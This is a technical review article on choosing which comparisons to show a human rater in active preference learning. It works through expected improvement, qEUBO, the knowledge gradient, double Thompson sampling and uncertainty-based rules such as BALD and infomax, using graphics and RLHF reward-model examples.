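# Choosing which examples to show a human rater: expected improvement, maximum variance and space-filling designs compared

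## Learning what someone likes from the choices they make

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person values from their choices. In active preference learning, the system also decides which options to show next. This decision matters a good deal because people answer slowly. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, introduce the problem with the example of a computer graphics artist who wants a particular surface but cannot find the settings for it.

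An artist adjusting a surface in a renderer has to use sliders with labels such as "specularity" and "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", and he may not know what the second one means. After each change he waits for a new image, and fixing one property can spoil another. When he makes a shiny surface duller, it becomes too dark, and when he corrects the darkness, the specularity looks wrong again. But he would recognise the right surface if he saw it, so Brochu and colleagues propose letting the software set the sliders. It renders two surfaces, the artist clicks on the better one, and from a series of clicks the software estimates his *valuation*, the unobserved score he gives to every possible surface. A *query* is one such question, a set of options (usually two) from which the person picks a favourite, and the *rater* is the person who answers.

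### Why compare, and what a comparison costs

Raters could instead give each item a score, say from 0 to 10, but a person's scale drifts, so an early seven and a late seven may not mean the same thing. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) adds two more problems. The first few items set the scale for all the rest, which is called anchoring, and different people use the same numbers differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language model responses, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's judgements.) The paper attributes part of this to people having no real preference about routine text, and if that is right, comparisons of such text would suffer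 too.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 subjects in each. Some subjects gave a number for every item: the area of a circle, a stranger's age, the distance between two cities. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, even though scores contain more information, since they determine an ordering but can't be recovered from one. The gap was wide for circles (6% against 18%) and distances (17% against 46%) and narrow for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where no true answer exists and "error" means disagreement between subjects. People who compared also finished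 sooner in every task, though probably in part because they gave only one answer for every two items. Shah and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people do not compare two things by first scoring each.

Still, a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and a score can carry several. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, favor ratings more. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, and a few of them show roughly how good an item is, whereas an early comparison may be between the two worst items in the pool. They suggest starting with ratings and adding comparisons to separate the best items. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest once the candidates are close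 in quality, and weaker at the start of a search through a large pool.

Each answer also takes time and money. There are r(r − 1)/2 pairs among r items, so the 38 materials in the user study of Brochu and colleagues make 703 pairs, and with continuous sliders the number has no limit. They thought that more than 50 queries would be unacceptable in a real application. Long texts take more time to compare than pictures. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses from a language model, and they agreed with one another only moderately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes and 10 to 70 cents per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human comparison at about $1.30, against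 one or two cents for a synthetic one, which language models both write and judge. Where a typical opinion will do, that gap is a strong reason not to use a human rater. But a language model can't replace the artist, because it has no access to the surface he has in mind.

### From choices to a valuation

Write f(x) for the rater's valuation of item x, where x is the list of slider settings. On any one occasion the rater judges by f(x) + e, where e is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Each item gets its own error. The rater picks r over c when f(r) + e_r is larger than f(c) + e_c, or in other words when e_c − e_r is smaller than f(r) − f(c). The difference between two independent errors has variance 2σ², and so

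P(r preferred to c) = Φ[(f(r) − f(c)) / (√2σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two items of equal valuation give a coin toss. If r is better by one σ, the rater picks it about 76% of the time, and if it is better by three σ, about 98%. Randomness of this kind is *aleatoric* uncertainty: σ describes the answers themselves, and more data would not make it smaller.

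Statisticians call this the probit model, and psychologists know it as the Thurstone–Mosteller law of comparative judgement. The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts a logistic curve in place of Φ:

P(r preferred to c) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(f(r) − f(c))])

The probit and logistic curves assume different noise, as Benavoli and Azzimonti explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024). Gaussian errors lead to the probit curve, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, lead to the logistic one. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and which one a study uses matters little for what follows.

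The choice model links valuations to answers, but it leaves open what the rater would think of a surface nobody has rendered yet. For that the system needs an assumption about how the valuation changes from one setting to the next. Brochu and colleagues, who build on work by Chu and Ghahramani from 2005, use a *Gaussian process*, a model of an unknown function that gives a predicted mean and a variance at every point. Before the first answer it treats the valuations of any finite set of items as jointly normal with mean zero. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between any two of them. A common one is

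k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2θ²)

which equals 1 when the two settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At a distance of θ it is 0.61 and at 3θ it is 0.01. The assumption is that similar settings please the rater about equally, while the valuation at one end of the space is no guide to the valuation at the other. How far "similar" reaches depends on the kernel's parameters, here θ, and a few dozen clicks are thin evidence for those. Brochu and colleagues first estimated them from the data, decided that this was unsound with so few answers, and fell back on rules of thumb.

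Now the answers come in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate valuation after M choices is proportional to its prior probability times M factors of the form Φ[…], one for each choice. If raters gave numerical scores with Gaussian noise, the result would be another Gaussian process and the formulas would be exact. The Φ factors spoil that. Brochu and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation: they find the single most probable set of valuations for the items in the queries so far, f_MAP, and replace the true distribution with a Gaussian that has its centre there and the same curvature at the peak. More exact methods exist, but they expected the choice of method to matter little when the answers are this uncertain, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still relies on the same approximation. For a new item x it gives

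μ(x) = kᵀ K⁻¹ f_MAP

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + C⁻¹)⁻¹ k

Here k is the list of covariances between x and the items the rater has already seen, K is the table of covariances among those items, and C measures how precisely the rater's choices determine those items' valuations. The mean is a weighted sum of their estimated valuations.

The variance formula starts with k(x, x), the uncertainty about x before the first query, and subtracts the amount by which the rater's answers have reduced it. That amount depends on k. Far from every item the rater has seen, all the entries of k are close to zero, so the variance stays almost as high as it was at the start. Variance grows with distance because a choice between two surfaces gives evidence about similar surfaces but hardly any about remote ones. If the rater could give one item an exact score, the variance elsewhere would be 1 − k², which is 0.22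 at a distance of θ/2 from that item, 0.63 at θ and 0.98 at 2θ. Real choices are noisier, so they reduce the variance less. This second kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that more data would remove it.

However many choices the rater makes, they determine the valuation only up to an additive constant, because both choice models contain only the difference f(r) − f(c). Adding ten to every valuation, for example, changes no probability. The constant therefore has to be set by convention. Shah and colleagues require the valuations to sum to zero, and the zero prior mean in a Gaussian process has much the same effect. For the same reason, the matrix C maps any constant shift to zero, so it has no inverse, and the variance formula needs the equivalent expression (I + CK)⁻¹C in place of (K + C⁻¹)⁻¹.

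Goldberger and Rudi describe a trap they fell into themselves, which is that learning the average level of all the items lowers every item's variance without helping to rank them. Ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about that average. A comparison can reduce uncertainty about the difference between two items, and the variance of that difference is s²(r) + s²(c) minus twice their covariance. Two items can each be very uncertain while their difference is not, for instance when they are near neighbours in a region the rater has never seen. Choosing the most uncertain items therefore may not give the most uncertain pair.

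### Choosing the next query

With a mean and a variance at every point, the system can choose queries in a loop. It shows the rater a pair, records the choice, updates the Gaussian process, scores the possible next queries, and asks the highest-scoring one. The scoring formula is the *query-selection rule*, often called an acquisition function in the literature. The materials gallery of Brochu and colleagues starts with four fixed queries. In their user study, one of the two images was always the *incumbent*, the item with the highest predicted valuation so far, so the rule only picked the challenger. Scoring uses computer time but doesn't require the rater, so the software can score many settings between clicks.

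Three rules are the main contenders.

- *Expected improvement* picks the item that would exceed the incumbent by the largest amount on average, with shortfalls counted as zero.
- *Maximum variance* picks the item, or the pair, whose predicted value is most uncertain.
- A *space-filling design* ignores the answers and spreads the items over the whole space, as a Latin hypercube does by cutting every dimension into n equal slices and placing n points so that each slice holds exactly one.

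In the 2007 user study, expected improvement needed less than half as many clicks as either of the other methods. But the task was to find one target image, and a system may need to learn what someone likes for other purposes. Researchers are still working on the artist's problem. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same probit model and Gaussian process to steer an image generator by a person's choices.

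### Responses in place of materials

Training a language model on human preferences poses the same problem, with responses in place of the artist's surfaces. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a *reward model* to them. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, which is another name for the valuation. Developers fit it by making the choices people made as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Here too only differences matter, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices.

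A neural network replaces the Gaussian process mainly because the computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that Gaussian processes also handle many dimensions badly. The artist has a handful of sliders, while a mid-sized language model represents a response by about four thousand numbers. An ordinary reward model, however, outputs a score with no variance, so any rule that needs a variance must get it from somewhere else. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, treat choosing which comparisons to collect on a limited budget as a problem of experimental design. CH-Wang and colleagues describe the usual practice as sampling two responses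 at random and asking which is better, which is most similar to the designs that ignore earlier answers.

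## The case for showing what might beat the current best

Brochu and colleagues based their 2007 argument for expected improvement on the fact that the artist needs only one surface. If the software finds it, he doesn't care how poorly it estimates his opinion of chrome or rubber, neither of which he wanted. Brochu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as optimisation, which means finding the peak of the valuation, rather than regression, which means estimating the valuation everywhere. A regression model fits the peak no better than any other place, so getting the peak right that way takes many more queries, most of them about surfaces irrelevant to what the artist is looking for.

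The software can't be certain of finding the peak either, because that would take too many samples. In their 2010 tutorial, Brochu and colleagues calculate the number needed when the valuation changes by at most C per unit of distance and each of d sliders runs from 0 to 1. Finding an item within ε of the best then takes (C/2ε)^d samples, even if the rater could give exact scores. For C = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is ten samples with one slider and a million with six. Brochu and colleagues instead choose the query that would help most on average, according to the model.

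### Deriving the formula

Močkus and colleagues proposed expected improvement in 1978. Write μ⁺ for the predicted valuation of the incumbent. If a new item x has valuation f(x), the improvement is

I(x) = max{0, f(x) − μ⁺}

A shortfall counts as zero because the artist can keep the incumbent when the new surface turns out worse. The Gaussian process predicts that f(x) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, so f(x) = μ + s·z, where z is a standard normal variable. Let

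Z = (μ − μ⁺) / s

be the number of standard deviations by which the new item's mean exceeds the incumbent's. The improvement is positive when z is greater than −Z, and its average is

EI(x) = ∫ (μ − μ⁺ + s·z) φ(z) dz, taken from −Z to ∞

where φ is the bell curve itself, the density of z. The area under the bell curve to the right of −Z is Φ(Z), and the integral of z·φ(z) over the same range is φ(Z). Therefore

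EI(x) = (μ − μ⁺) Φ(Z) + s φ(Z)

An item with no uncertainty (s = 0) scores zero. For all others, the score rises with the mean at the rate Φ(Z) and with the standard deviation at the rate φ(Z). Both rates are always positive, so an item can be chosen because its mean is high or because its value is uncertain, and nobody has to set a parameter to balance the two.

### The chance of an improvement and its size

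An older rule, which Kushner proposed in 1964, picks the item with the highest *probability of improvement*. That probability is just Φ(Z), and it ignores how large the improvement would be. Take an incumbent with a predicted valuation of 1.0 and three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.12 |
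| B | 1.05 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.05 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 13% | 0.06 |

For A, Z is zero, so only the second term remains, which gives 0.3 × 0.399 = 0.12. For C, Z is −1.11 and the score is −1 × 0.133 + 0.9 × 0.215 = 0.06. Probability of improvement picks B, which will almost certainly beat the incumbent, but only slightly. Maximum variance picks C, and expected improvement picks A. When C beats the incumbent, it wins by more than A does (0.45 on average, against 0.24), but it wins much less often.

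Users of the older rule can fix it by requiring an improvement of at least some margin ξ, but the choice then depends on the margin. In the example, a margin below 0.06 selects B, a margin between 0.06 and 0.5 selects A, and anything larger selects C. Jones, whose 2001 review Brochu and colleagues quote, found the rule extremely sensitive to the margin. If it is too small, the search nearly exhausts the area around the current best before moving on, and if it is too large, the search is slow to refine a promising item. A margin is useful for perceptual tasks, however, because it can equal the smallest difference a person can see. Expected improvement can also take a margin, though it seems to need only a small one. The tutorial reports that 0.01 worked well in almost all cases in Lizotte's experiments.

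The 2007 paper by Brochu and colleagues prints the formula for minimising a cost, (μ⁺ − μ)Φ(d) + sφ(d) with d = (μ⁺ − μ)/s. If copied unchanged and used on a valuation, it would give C a score of 1.06 and A only 0.12. The paper's definition of improvement has the right sign, and the later queries in its gallery tended towards high valuations, so the software presumably used the right sign too. The 2010 tutorial prints the maximisation form.

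### When the rule explores

In regions far from any example the rater has seen, the model falls back on its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Against an incumbent of 1.0, such a region scores 0.083, so A comes first. If further choices then cut A's standard deviation to 0.2 and leave the means unchanged, A's score falls to 0.080 and the rule selects from the unexplored region instead. Against an incumbent of 2.0, the same region would score less than 0.01, and the rule would not select from it for a long time. Expected improvement saves queries by skipping such regions, but this is risky because the model's low prediction there comes from the prior and not from anything the rater has said.

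In the tutorial's one-dimensional example, expected improvement stops sampling around one point once the model predicts a minimal chance of improvement there, while the *upper confidence bound*, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, keeps exploring that area.

At the start of a search the picture is different. If every predicted mean equals the incumbent's, Z is zero everywhere and the formula shrinks to

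EI(x) = s φ(0) = 0.399 s

When all items have the same predicted mean, the one with the largest standard deviation also has the largest expected improvement, so both rules choose it. This is nearly true for the first queries, because the prior mean is zero everywhere and a few clicks barely change it. Brochu and colleagues describe the same pattern in the materials gallery, where the first few examples have high variance and later ones tend to have high valuations. A trial that stops after a few queries is therefore too short to distinguish the two rules.

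### What a choice leaves out

Močkus had measurements in mind. An engineer who tests a new design gets a number and can subtract the old number from it. The artist's click shows only which of two surfaces he preferred on that occasion, so the system never observes an improvement, and even the incumbent's value is an estimate. Brochu and colleagues partly allow for this by taking as incumbent the item with the highest predicted mean rather than the last winner, which may have won by chance. The model still remains uncertain even about items that the rater has already judged, and *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason rules for choice data must differ from the standard ones.

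The formula above treats μ⁺ as an exact number. Whether x is an improvement depends on the difference f(x) − f(x⁺), where x⁺ is the incumbent. The standard deviation of that difference, s_d, depends on the two items' variances and their covariance, and replacing s with s_d can reverse the ranking. Suppose the incumbent has a standard deviation of 0.4, A is a close neighbour whose valuation has a correlation of 0.9 with the incumbent's, and C is unrelated to both. The difference between A and the incumbent has a standard deviation of 0.18, so A's score drops from 0.12 to 0.074, while C's rises from 0.06 to 0.080. A is so similar to the incumbent that it can hardly be much better, and the original formula does not account for this.

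### Judging the pair as a whole

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, object that most rules for choosing pairs are heuristics, including the one from 2007. They start by asking which query the system should choose if it had only one left. After the rater answers, the system will recommend the item with the highest predicted valuation. The value V of a query is that highest prediction averaged over the possible answers, and the best last query has the largest V. Researchers call this rule the *knowledge gradient*. It takes a lot of computation, because scoring a single query requires a search over all items for every answer the rater might give.

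Their rule is much simpler. It picks the query whose best item has the highest expected valuation:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max{f(x₁), …, f(x_q)}]

The name stands for the *expected utility of the best option*, and q is the number of options in the query. With two options, the expectation works out as

μ(x₂) + (μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)) Φ(Z_d) + s_d φ(Z_d), with Z_d = (μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)) / s_d

where s_d is now the standard deviation of f(x₁) − f(x₂). In other words, it is the predicted valuation of one item plus the expected improvement of the other item over it, with the correct variance. If one of the two has to be the incumbent, the rule reduces to the corrected version of expected improvement from the example. Nielsen and colleagues had already used a rule of this kind in 2014 to personalise hearing aids, with the user's latest favourite in the fixed place. Without that restriction, the system chooses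 both items together.

For a rater who never errs, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the simple rule gives a best possible last query. After the rater answers, the system can always recommend the item he chose, so the V of a query is at least as large as its qEUBO. For any query, the items that the system would recommend after each possible answer can themselves form a new query. On average, the best item in the new query is worth at least as much as those recommendations, so its qEUBO is at least as large as the V of the old query. The highest qEUBO and the highest V are therefore equal, and a query with the highest qEUBO also has the highest V.

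Real raters make errors. If those errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with the valuations divided by a noise level λ, the query that the rule picks falls short of the best error-free query by at most 0.28λ when there are two options. The guarantee therefore weakens as the rater becomes less consistent.

The benchmarks in *qEUBO* cover six problems with four to seven dimensions. Three are standard mathematical test functions. The others come from a car design problem, people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation of particles that should look like fire, for which the researchers collected 100 human comparisons and fitted a model to them. Simulated raters with moderate noise gave all the answers. Each run began with four random queries per dimension, followed by 150 that the rule selected. With two options per query, qEUBO came closest to the best item on every problem except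 the car design. Batch expected improvement, which picks both items at once, came second overall. It did about as well as qEUBO at first but tended to stall later.

The researchers also set the noise so that the simulated rater erred in 10, 20 or 30% of comparisons between very good items. As the guarantee would suggest, qEUBO led by the most at the lowest noise level, but it still led at the highest. Queries with four options reached a given quality in fewer rounds than pairs did, and six options improved little on four. A person takes longer to look at four options than at two, though, so effort falls by less than the number of rounds does.

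The rule took 7 to 12 seconds to find each query, compared with 6 to 9 for batch expected improvement. An artist would notice this wait, so Astudillo and colleagues suggest computing the next query for each possible answer while the artist is still looking at the current query.

### Can expected improvement get stuck?

The same paper proves that batch expected improvement can fail to find the best item no matter how many queries it gets. The example has four items. Items 1 and 2 have known valuations of −1 and 0, while the valuations of items 3 and 4 are uncertain. With probability 0.3 (any value below a third works), items 3 and 4 are both better than item 2, with one valued at 1 and the other at ½. Otherwise both are worse than item 2, with one at −½ and the other at −1. In either case, items 3 and 4 are equally likely to be the better of the two.

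Item 2 is the incumbent. Batch expected improvement gives the pair of 3 and 4 a score of 0.3, because in the good case one of them is worth 1. A pair of item 2 with either of the others scores only 0.225. So the rater has to compare 3 with 4, and his answer shows which of them is better. It does not show whether they are better than item 2, since he would answer in the same way in the good case and in the bad one. The probability of the good case stays at 0.3, the same pair comes out on top again, and this goes on for ever. The system keeps recommending item 2, at an average loss of 0.3. The proof is sound. (The appendix to *qEUBO* overstates one predicted mean by a factor of two, but the argument uses only its sign.)

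qEUBO avoids the trap. It gives the pair of 3 and 4 a score of −0.05, because it counts the bad case in full, and it pairs item 2 with one of the others instead. But the rule that Brochu and colleagues used in their gallery avoids it too. That rule puts the incumbent into every query, so it would compare item 2 with item 3 or 4 and soon find out which is better. The proof counts against choosing both items by expected improvement, and it leaves the 2007 method untouched.

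Something similar can happen in practice when a product is already in use and people know it well. Astudillo and colleagues imitated this by starting a seven-dimensional search with several comparisons between one good item and random others. Batch expected improvement then avoided the good item and made little progress, while qEUBO improved steadily. Astudillo and colleagues also prove that qEUBO's expected shortfall vanishes faster than 1/n after n queries. The proof assumes a finite set of items and a rater whose probability of picking the better of any two stays above some fixed value greater than one half. Sliders don't meet that condition, because the choice between two nearly identical settings is almost random.

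More recent results are kinder to expected improvement. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found a way to compute the knowledge gradient for pairs without simplifying the noise. If x₁ beats x₂, the predicted valuation of any item x moves from μ(x) to

μ(x) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] · Cov[f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)] / √(Var[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + 1)

where τ is the expected difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) divided by the same square root, and the 1 is the variance of the noise in the comparison. An item gains from the result to the extent that its valuation goes together with the winner's lead. They tested the exact rule on six functions with two to seven dimensions, over 100 queries after the initial ones. With low noise it beat all its rivals on every function except one. They also included log expected improvement, a standard rule that they did not adapt to choices in any way, and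 found it competitive with both qEUBO and the exact knowledge gradient.

This fits badly with batch expected improvement's clear second place in 2023. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which pair has the highest score, but it makes that pair easier for a computer to find when all the scores are very small. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from the numerical search rather than the rule. The tests also used different functions and shorter runs, so qEUBO's advantage over expected improvement looks real but not dependable.

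Wu and Gardner point out that once qEUBO has located a promising region, it tends to choose two items that both lie almost on top of the estimated peak. This matters more with people than in simulations, because the rule assumes an error-free answer and so doesn't penalize a comparison that the rater can barely make. The exact knowledge gradient spaces its pairs around the peak and uses the slope to infer where the top is. In their two-dimensional case study, qEUBO ended marginally closer to the best item than the exact knowledge gradient did, with a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191, but the simulated rater made no errors, which is unlikely with a human.

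### Double Thompson sampling

Another way to look for a better item is to draw lots. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one possible valuation at random, in proportion to its probability given the answers so far, and picks the item that would be best if that valuation were true. A comparison needs two items, so *double Thompson sampling* does this twice. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use this version to choose between candidate responses from a language model:

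1. Draw a valuation at random and take the response that it ranks highest.
2. Draw another valuation independently and take its highest-ranked response.
3. If both draws give the same response, repeat step 2 until they differ. After a fixed number of failures, take the second response at random.
4. Show the rater the two responses.

Each item appears about as often as the model thinks it might be the best. In the example with A, B and C, if the predictions are independent, C has the highest valuation in roughly one draw in ten, so the rater sometimes sees it. An item that is certain to be mediocre never appears. Dwaracherla and colleagues contrast this with rules that choose queries only for the information they provide, which can use queries to refine the score of a response that earlier answers have shown to be poor.

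The method comes from *dueling bandits*, a family of problems in which a system repeatedly picks two of K items and observes which one wins. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate probability distribution for each pair, based only on how often each item has beaten the other. They don't assume that similar items have similar valuations. A draw from these distributions gives a complete table of winning chances. The system first picks the item that beats the most others in the table, then picks the item with the best chance against it in a fresh draw.

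Random draws alone are not enough. Suppose item 1 beats every other item, but only 50.1% of the time, while item 2 loses narrowly to item 1 and beats all the rest with certainty. The draws will favour item 2 for a long time. Wu and Liu therefore exclude items that are unlikely to be the winner, judging by upper limits on their winning chances. They also allow the system to pair an item with itself. This would be a pointless question for the artist, but they aim to minimise the total loss from showing inferior items, so a system that has found the winner should show nothing else. They prove that, with K items, this loss grows no faster than K² log T over T queries, and more slowly in K when a single item beats all others. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, points out that the method breaks ties at random and so keeps exploring every potential winner,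 which increases the loss when there are several.

With Gaussian processes, Thompson sampling has done worse than its rivals. It came third in the qEUBO benchmarks, behind batch expected improvement, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* also ranks it below qEUBO. But it only needs a model that can produce random draws, not a formula for the mean or variance, so it is easy to combine with a neural network. In the language model experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, it needed far fewer queries than choosing pairs at random.

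### Other models and more sliders

Challenging the current best doesn't require a Gaussian process. In *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, Bemporad and Piga (2019) model the rater's valuation as a sum of simple bumps centred on the items he has seen, with heights that fit his choices as closely as possible. The rater then compares the current best with a new item that has a good predicted valuation, lies far from earlier items, or does some of both. Since distance doesn't depend on the fitted valuation, the search keeps exploring even when the fit is poor. For the same number of comparisons, their results were similar to those of preferential Bayesian optimisation (the general name for the Gaussian process approach) and sometimes better, with less computing.

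In *LILO* (2025), the rater writes feedback in ordinary language instead of clicking. A language model turns the comments into pairwise choices, a Gaussian process estimates the rater's valuation from those choices, and the two-option form of qEUBO guides the search.

The number of sliders is a harder limit. Expected improvement, qEUBO and Thompson sampling all search the whole space, and each slider adds a dimension, so the space grows so quickly that most of it stays unexplored. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* searches only near a good item. One of its methods stays inside a region and adjusts the region's size during the search. Another, GIPBO, estimates which way the valuation rises from the current item and steps in that direction. In tests on artificial functions and control tasks, the local methods did best on problems with many dimensions and where the peak was steep, while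 the global rules remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer dimensions. A local search also depends on a good starting region, since it may otherwise end at a lower peak.

At each step, GIPBO compares the current item with the one whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about the slope. The purpose is still to find the best item, but GIPBO chooses each query by a form of variance reduction confined to the area around the current item, rather than by expected improvement.

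## The case for asking where the model is least certain

Suppose the artist finds his surface, then learns that it takes too long to render and wants the best of the faster materials instead. A search by expected improvement will have collected little data on those, because it stops querying materials once they look inferior. A good model of how he values all the materials would let the software pick one without another query. Maximum variance builds toward such a model by placing each query where the model is least certain, so the finished model can serve purposes that nobody had in mind at the start.

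In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) accept that a system should ideally choose the queries that most reduce the loss from its later mistakes. To do so, it has to know how bad each mistake would be and which items it will meet, and often nobody knows either. People may also want one model for several tasks, or may only be exploring, in which case it is hard to say how bad any mistake would be. Even with full knowledge, finding the best queries usually takes a lot of computation. Houlsby and colleagues therefore aim to rule out wrong models of the rater as fast as possible, whatever the model is for.

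Zhao and Jun (2026) make a similar point about reward models in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. If a reward model identifies the best of three responses to a prompt but ranks the other two in the wrong order, they still consider it defective, because training a language model depends on the relative quality of all its responses.

### Four measures of uncertainty

"Least certain" can refer to at least four quantities. We can compare them using a set of models of the rater that are equally plausible given his answers so far. These can be random draws from a Gaussian process or an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same choices from different random starting values. For a pair r and c, each model gives a difference in valuation, d = f(r) − f(c), and a probability p that the rater picks r. The average of p over the models is p̄.

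- The *variance of the valuation* is s²(x) for a single item and Var(d), the variance of the difference, for a pair.
- The *variance of the choice probability* is Var(p), the average of (p − p̄)² over the models. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the rule that maximises it *infomax*.
- The *entropy of the predicted choice* is h(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄). It equals 1 bit at 50:50 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain.
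- The *mutual information* between the answer and the model is h(p̄) minus the average of h(p) over the models. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule that maximises it *BALD*, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

The table applies them to four pairs, with two equally plausible models and the Bradley–Terry formula to convert p into d.

| Pair | p under the two models | Variance of d | Variance of p | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
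|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.999 and 0.7 | 9.2 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

A, B and C have the same entropy, but a query about A is wasted. Both models predict a coin toss for A, so they remain equally plausible whichever item the rater picks. The uncertainty about A is entirely aleatoric. A comparison between two copies of the same surface would also have maximal entropy. The uncertainty about B is mostly epistemic, because the models contradict each other and one answer moves the odds between them from even to nine to one.

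The variance of d is highest for D, because the models' estimates of how much better r is differ most there. Both models still rate r as better, so the rater will probably pick r and the software will learn little. Infomax and BALD both rank B first, but they rank C and D differently. An answer about C always shifts the odds between the models to seven to three. For D, the rater usually picks r, which shifts the odds less, but about 15% of the time the rater picks c, which nearly rules out the model that gave r a probability of 0.999. An answer about D is more informative on average, so BALD ranks D higher. Infomax ranks C higher because it uses only the gap between the probabilities, which is 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D.

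The answer's total variance splits exactly into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + Var(p)

For A this is 0.25 + 0, and for B it is 0.09 + 0.16. Infomax maximises the second term, the variance of p across the ensemble. It needs only an ensemble and some arithmetic, so it is practical for large neural networks. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that generates sixteen responses to each prompt, calculates this variance over 100 ensemble members for every pair of responses, and asks the rater about the pair with the highest value.

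### From variance to information

Maximum variance makes most sense for numerical measurements. If every measurement has the same Gaussian noise, with variance σ², then a measurement at x provides

½ log₂(1 + s²(x)/σ²)

bits of information about the unknown function. This rises with s²(x), so the most uncertain point is also the most informative one. Entropy works equally well here, because the noise contributes the same amount everywhere.

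The noise in a choice between two items depends on the pair and is greatest when the items are equally good. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so when the models disagree only slightly, the spread in p is about p(1 − p) times the spread in d. The infomax score is therefore about [p(1 − p)]² · Var(d), while the BALD score is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) · Var(d). The factor p(1 − p) is small when the answer is predictable, so BALD reduces the scores of predictable pairs and infomax applies the same reduction twice, whereas Var(d) alone doesn't account for predictability.

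BALD starts from a natural definition. Let H be the entropy of the model's beliefs about the valuation. The best next query is the one whose answer should reduce H the most:

H[valuation] − average over answers of H[valuation, given the answer]

In this form the calculation is unworkable for a Gaussian process, because a function over continuous sliders has infinitely many values and its entropy isn't well defined. The software would also have to refit the model for each possible answer to each possible query. But information is symmetric, so the answer reveals as much about the valuation as the valuation reveals about the answer. Houlsby and colleagues use this symmetry to rewrite the formula as h(p̄) minus the average of h(p). This version uses only the entropies of two-way choices and requires fitting the model only once per query.

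For pairs, they treat the difference f(r) − f(c) as a single function of both items. That function is itself a Gaussian process, and the covariance between pairs (r, c) and (r′, c′) is

k(r, r′) + k(c, c′) − k(r, c′) − k(c, r′)

Let μ_d and s_d be the predicted mean and standard deviation of the difference, in units where √2σ = 1. The BALD score is then approximately

h(Φ(μ_d / √(s_d² + 1))) − C · exp(−μ_d² / (2(s_d² + C²))) / √(s_d² + C²), with C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04

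The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, and the second is the part of that entropy due to the rater's noise. A pair with μ_d = 0 and s_d = 1 scores 0.28 bits. If one item has a predicted lead of 2 and s_d stays at 1, the score falls to 0.12 bits. If s_d is zero, the score is essentially zero whatever the lead. The formula replaces an intractable integral with a bell curve, which changes that integral by at most 0.27%. The Gaussian approximation to the valuation matters much more. Brochu and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. On a cancer dataset, the queries that BALD chose with it lost about 40% of the information in the best query, compared with about 7% for expectation propagation, a more accurate method.

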